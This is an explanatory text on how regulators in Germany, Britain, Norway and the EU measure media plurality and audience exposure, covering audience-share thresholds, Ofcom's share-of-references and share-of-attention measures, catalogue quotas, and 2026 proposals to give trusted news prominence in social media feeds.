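Under a treaty between the German states, a private company whose channels take an average of 30% of television viewing over a year is presumed to have dominant power over public opinion. The company then can't get a licence for another channel or buy a stake in one. Regulators can also require it to sell stakes or give airtime to independent producers.

A company can face the same restrictions at 25% of viewing if it is also strong in related media markets. Under this lower threshold, it may deduct up to five percentage points if its main channel carries regional programmes and independent producers' programmes. With the full deduction, a company with 29% would count as having 24%. Variety within a channel can therefore partly offset a large audience share.

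The hardest problem has been counting other media alongside television. In 2006 the commission that applies the rule blocked the publisher Axel Springer from taking over the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1, whose channels had about 22% of viewing. It converted Springer's newspapers and other businesses into equivalent shares of television viewing, including 17 percentage points for the tabloid *Bild*, and arrived at a total of about 42%. Germany's highest administrative court ruled the decision unlawful in 2014, long after Springer had given up the purchase.

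There is no agreed way to weigh reading a tabloid against watching an evening of television, so the commission's 42% was always open to challenge. The 30% figure is easier to defend because it comes from one medium and one kind of measurement. But it includes football and quiz shows as well as news, and it leaves out social media. It also doesn't measure what individuals watch. Two companies with 29% each would not trigger the presumption even if each viewer watched only one of them.

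### How Ofcom measures news consumption

British regulators have gone further in measuring what people use. Ofcom's *Measurement framework for media plurality* (2015) covers news and current affairs on television, radio, in print and online. It combines the number of sources available with measures of how many people use them, how often, and how much they trust them. It also considers factors that are hard to quantify, such as an owner's control over editors. Ofcom calls consumption the most useful starting point and says availability offers "limited insight in isolation".

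Its main cross-media measure is the share of references. Researchers ask people which news sources they use and how often, then weight each answer by frequency. A source's share is its part of the weighted total. Because researchers ask the same question about every medium, they avoid Germany's problem of converting between media. However, a glance at a headline and a half-hour bulletin count equally if people report them equally often.

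Ofcom later developed a second measure, the share of attention, from Prat's work on media power. In the example in Ofcom's *Measuring media plurality*, one person uses the BBC and ITV once a week each, and another uses only ITV once a week. ITV has two of the three references, or 67%. To calculate the share of attention, Ofcom works out how each person divides their use between sources, then averages the results. ITV gets half of the first person's attention and all of the second's, an average of 75%. This figure is higher because the share of attention gives more weight to people who depend on one source.

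The framework also records whether people get their news from one source or several, known as multi-sourcing, and is one of the few official tools that measure the variety of an individual's consumption. In the consultation that preceded the framework, Ofcom described an ideal market as one in which "the large majority of individuals" use a range of sources, but it set no minimum number of sources or people. Ofcom leaves government and Parliament to decide how much plurality is sufficient. It advised against capping any company's share of the news market because a fixed limit could not account for circumstances.

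Ofcom had planned to include the HHI as well, but removed it in 2015 after consultation. It preferred to look at market shares directly, which it considered simpler and less mechanical.

### From a share to a decision

Ofcom's figures matter most when somebody wants to buy a media company. In 2020 it advised on the purchase of the *i* newspaper by Daily Mail and General Trust (DMGT), the owner of the *Daily Mail*. The deal would raise DMGT's share of references from 3.57% to 3.63%. Ofcom saw no meaningful loss of plurality, expected the *i* to keep its own voice and did not recommend a fuller investigation.

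In 2020, Ofcom put DMGT's share of all the news that people said they used, including television and websites, at less than 4%. When DMGT tried to buy the *Telegraph* six years later, the UK government (2026) noted in a letter explaining why the minister might intervene that DMGT already had 50.62% of the market for national daily print newspapers. The figures differ so much because the second counts only printed dailies. The smaller figure is better for judging DMGT's place in people's news diets. The larger one would matter more if newspapers influence politicians and set the subjects that broadcasters cover, which neither figure measures.

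The minister did intervene, which obliged Ofcom to report on plurality and the competition authority to report on competition, according to a statement published by the UK Parliament. Tobitt (2026), in *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal*, reported that a different buyer, the German publisher Axel Springer, completed its purchase of the paper on 30 June. The next large case was Sky's planned purchase of ITV's media business. According to Telecompaper's *Sky, ITV merger referred for public interest, competition investigation*, the minister intervened there too, again partly because of concerns about plurality.

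Under this system, only a merger can trigger a test. If the Courier's readership rose from 500 to 910 because its rivals got worse, there would be no test. Ofcom pointed out this gap in 2010 and later recommended a review of plurality every four or five years.

The figures also depend on people's memories. The LSE Media Policy Project (2015) found it puzzling that Ofcom relied on surveys for online news when companies routinely collect data on actual use. Ofcom has since compared its survey with tracking data and found that people visit more news websites than they report. Prior found that people exaggerate their television news viewing, so a single correction for bad memory would not work for both.

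Tracking can record that someone spent 20 minutes on Facebook, but not which news they saw there. Recording people's screens would solve this, but Ofcom considers it too expensive to do routinely on a large scale. Ofcom's survey also doesn't clearly separate publishers from the services that carry their work. A person who reads a BBC article in the Apple News app may report using the BBC, Apple News or both. The first answer leaves out Apple's influence over what people find, the second leaves out where the reporting came from, and the third counts one article twice.

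### Norway counts use without waiting for a merger

In 2016 Norway abolished its legal limits on media ownership and kept only a duty to disclose ownership. The government commission that reported the following year therefore had to propose a new goal for the state. It proposed that every citizen should be able to use a range of independent outlets, and Moe and colleagues turned this goal into a method.

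The Norwegian Media Authority has since published what it calls media diversity accounts. They cover who provides media, what the media contain and what people use, which is close to Napoli's division into source, content and exposure. The part on use describes the whole population and groups within it, and the authority can collect the data without a merger to review.

Politicians can use the accounts when they decide on newspaper subsidies or the public broadcaster's duties, but they don't have to act when the accounts show that a group consumes a narrow range of content. This is a weakness for anyone who wants the findings to lead to change, but it gives companies little reason to manipulate the figures. It also suits the commission's aim, since a group's low use of news does not show whether its members lack access or interest.

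### The position in 2023

Britain and Norway were unusual in measuring what audiences consumed. Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj compared 13 initiatives to assess or promote exposure diversity. Eight were research projects, broadcasters ran one, and only four came from policy. Those four were Ofcom's framework, Australian and Canadian plans that had not yet taken effect, and a yearly European Audiovisual Observatory study of which works online video shops promote, which measured prominence rather than viewing.

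The researchers found the initiatives partly by asking the people they interviewed to suggest more, so the list can't show how common such work was. It is more useful for comparing methods:

| | Four policy initiatives | Nine others |
|---|---|---|
| Used counts or percentages | Three (no information for Canada) | Five |
| Used distances between items | None | Seven |
| Used experiments | None | Five |

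The comparison lists Ofcom as using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), but Ofcom had dropped it eight years earlier. With that entry corrected, none of the policy initiatives used an index that combines the number of categories with the balance between them.

Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj recommend that policymakers use measures of distance, since counts ignore how different two newspapers are. The recommendation is sound as a matter of measurement, but it is harder for a regulator to follow than for a researcher, because an official table of how far apart the country's newspapers are would amount to a government opinion about each of them. Distances between languages, countries of origin or types of programme would be less sensitive.

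A Canadian law enacted in April 2023 lets the broadcasting regulator require online services to make Canadian programmes easier to discover, but does not let it order them to use a particular algorithm. The regulator still has to decide how companies would prove that people can discover these programmes.

### European rules on catalogues and viewing

The European Union's best-known figure in this field applies to supply. Since a 2018 revision of its audiovisual directive, video-on-demand services must devote at least 30% of their catalogues to European works and give those works prominence. Small services can be exempt. The Commission's guidelines base the share on the number of titles and treat each season of a series as one title, so a ten-hour season counts the same as a 90-minute film.

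A service can comply without anyone watching more European works. Suppose it has 9,000 titles, of which 2,000, or about 22%, are European. It could reach 30% by adding 1,000 European titles, or by deleting 2,334 non-European ones, which would give customers less choice. Either way, customers who spent 10% of their viewing time on European works might still spend 10%.

Viewing data would show whether audiences watched European works, but the law sets no target for viewing and the public figures are of little help. Netflix's published figures for 2023, for example, are global, so they can't show what share of viewing in France or Poland went to European works. The definition of "European" also extends beyond the EU to include British productions, so a popular British crime series counts towards the quota in Spain even if viewers there see almost nothing from Spain's EU neighbours.

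The quota may still benefit production by funding films that would not otherwise exist, and a regulator can test this by counting productions. The duty to give European works prominence is closer to exposure, but a work placed on the home screen counts as prominent even if nobody watches it.

### What newer EU laws ask about exposure

The European Media Freedom Act has applied in most respects since August 2025. Under the act, audiences should have access to a plurality of editorially independent media content, a standard that concerns what is available to them. The act also requires EU countries to assess media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism, including their effects on the formation of public opinion. Authorities can hardly judge those effects without audience data, but the act does not prescribe a diversity index or a maximum share.

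Audience data may improve because companies that measure audiences have to use methods that are transparent and open to checking, and those with their own systems must submit to independent audits. This could help a regulator compare the audience of a newspaper's app with that of a video platform that has so far counted its own views. From May 2027, people will also have a right to change the default layout of devices and menus that control their access to audiovisual media. A viewer could put a regional channel where the manufacturer had put a streaming service. This right makes varied consumption easier for people who already want it, but does little for those who never open the settings.

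The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess each year whether their services, including their recommender systems, could harm fundamental rights such as media pluralism, and to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. Independent auditors check their compliance. The act does not specify how to measure a loss of pluralism, so one platform could report the number of publishers in the average feed while another reports the share of users who see only one political side. Both could conclude that the risk was low, and nobody could compare the two results. The data that researchers can request under the act may reveal more than the companies' own assessments.

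These platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. Whether this version produces a more varied feed depends on what replaces the profile. A list of the newest posts from accounts someone follows will be as narrow as those accounts. A list of the most popular items, the same for everyone, could concentrate the whole audience's consumption, as it did in Zielnicki and colleagues' simulation of Netflix.

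The Media Pluralism Monitor is a research tool, not a law. A centre at the European University Institute in Florence asks experts in each EU country, and in several candidate countries, about legal protection, the media market, political independence and social inclusion. The centre converts the answers into risk percentages. The market questions cover the combined audience share of the largest owners, so the monitor does use consumption data. In the Courier's town, the four largest outlets would have 94% of readers, compared with 40% if readership were equal.

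Such a share measures dominance but can't show whether people combine outlets. A country's overall risk score is even less informative about exposure, because a new law protecting journalists from lawsuits could lower it without changing what anyone reads. The score has no direct legal effect, although the European Commission uses the monitor in its yearly rule-of-law reports.

### Trusted news in the feed

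In 2026 Britain and Germany considered rules that would give selected news providers more prominence on social media. Similar rules already existed for television menus, where a regulator can check whether a channel's button is on the first screen. A feed is harder to inspect because it differs for every user and changes every time someone opens it.

*Britain.* The government's culture department, DCMS, opened a consultation in June with *Watch this Space* (2026). Tobitt (2026), in *News publishers could be made prominent on Youtube and social feeds*, reported that ministers wanted to ask companies such as YouTube and Meta to make certain news providers more prominent voluntarily, and could legislate if they did not. These providers could include the BBC, ITV and other public service broadcasters, along with "trustworthy" national and local publishers. They might, for instance, be more likely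 to appear at the top when someone searches a platform for news.

The government had not settled who counts as trustworthy. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it also asked whether the status should be permanent or apply only in a crisis. Extra prominence during a flood would mostly help people find reliable instructions, and variety would hardly matter, while a permanent rule would influence which newsrooms people came across every day. The consultation closed on 31 August (The Freelance, *Defend public service broadcasters*, 2026). In late September, *'Platforms Will Push Back'* (Taylor, 2026) still described a requirement as something the government might impose.

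*Germany.* In November, the German states were consulting on a draft treaty with a more detailed plan. At least every fifth recommendation in a feed would have to come from a provider with "public value" status, according to Menschen Machen Medien's *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen*. The states had not agreed on the final proportion, or on whether the recommended items must help people form opinions or could be anything from an approved broadcaster, such as a quiz show.

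Providers could apply to the state media authorities, which would look at their spending on areas such as news, documentaries, regional information, editorial staff and accessibility. Public broadcasters would qualify automatically, as would RTL and Sat.1, private channels that have to carry regional programmes. The states disagreed about extending this to publishers that accept the rules of the German Press Council.

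The media lawyer Jan Christopher Kalbhenn supports trying the plan out, and says that the criteria are quantitative and involve no political judgement. Another media lawyer, Jörg Frederik Ferreau, agrees that a provider's political leaning must not matter but objects to automatic status. Signing the Press Council's code does not necessarily make a publisher invest more in variety, and a public channel that specialises in entertainment may not invest more either. Ferreau's objection is strong, because automatic status would reward the type of organisation rather than what it adds to the supply.

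Users could hide particular sources or switch off the extra recommendations. This partly answers the objection that the state would be choosing what people see, but it also lets the people least interested in news easily avoid the rule.

A less prominent provision in the draft may do more for variety. It would require platforms to let journalistic publishers link to their own sites free of charge, and would bar platforms from demoting posts for containing such links. The provision would apply to journalistic publishers in general, so a small outlet could benefit without first obtaining public value status.

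### Why prominence may not add variety

A rule that promotes selected outlets changes variety in a direction that depends on what people saw before. Suppose each of three people sees 20 recommendations a day, and a new rule reserves four of them for approved providers:

| Feed before the rule | The four reserved places | Effective number of sources, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 different sources | All go to one public broadcaster | 20, then 12.5 |
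| One influencer | Go to four different providers | 1, then 1.5 |
| 16 items from an influencer, four from a public broadcaster | All go to that broadcaster | 1.5, then 1.5 |

The effective numbers here are calculated from the HHI. The first person's feed becomes less varied because four sources lose space to one. The third person's feed already meets the quota, so it doesn't change. This could be common where public broadcasters are popular. Giving the BBC extra prominence, for example, would often promote a source people already use.

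Only the second person's feed becomes more varied, and that variety is measured in items shown, not items opened. If this person scrolls past the four new items and opens five posts by the influencer, the effective number of sources opened remains 1. People may well open some of the new items, but what they consume tends to change less than what a service shows them, as in the Netflix and *Aftenposten* experiments.

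The effect on the whole audience could also differ from the effect on each person. If a million people with different hobbies all start to see the same public broadcaster, each person's feed may become slightly more varied, but their feeds will have more in common. People worried about isolation would welcome this, while those worried about dominance would want to know how many providers share the reserved places and whether the largest ones get most of them.

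Prominence can be worthwhile even if it adds no variety. Its supporters mainly want people to see more reliable news, which may be a better goal than variety for people who see hardly any. In the closest test so far, Stray and colleagues' system added reliable news to feeds. This slightly reduced polarization but did not increase people's knowledge of the news. The German quota would take up more of the feed and apply to everyone, so its effects could differ.

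The authorities could use a platform's log of recommendations to check whether it had met a quota of one in five, but they would also need records of what users opened to find out whether people's news diets had widened. Comparing users who kept the recommendations with users who switched them off would be misleading, because people who like news are more likely to keep them. The states could instead introduce the rule for a randomly chosen half of users a few months before the rest, and compare how many sources the two halves opened.
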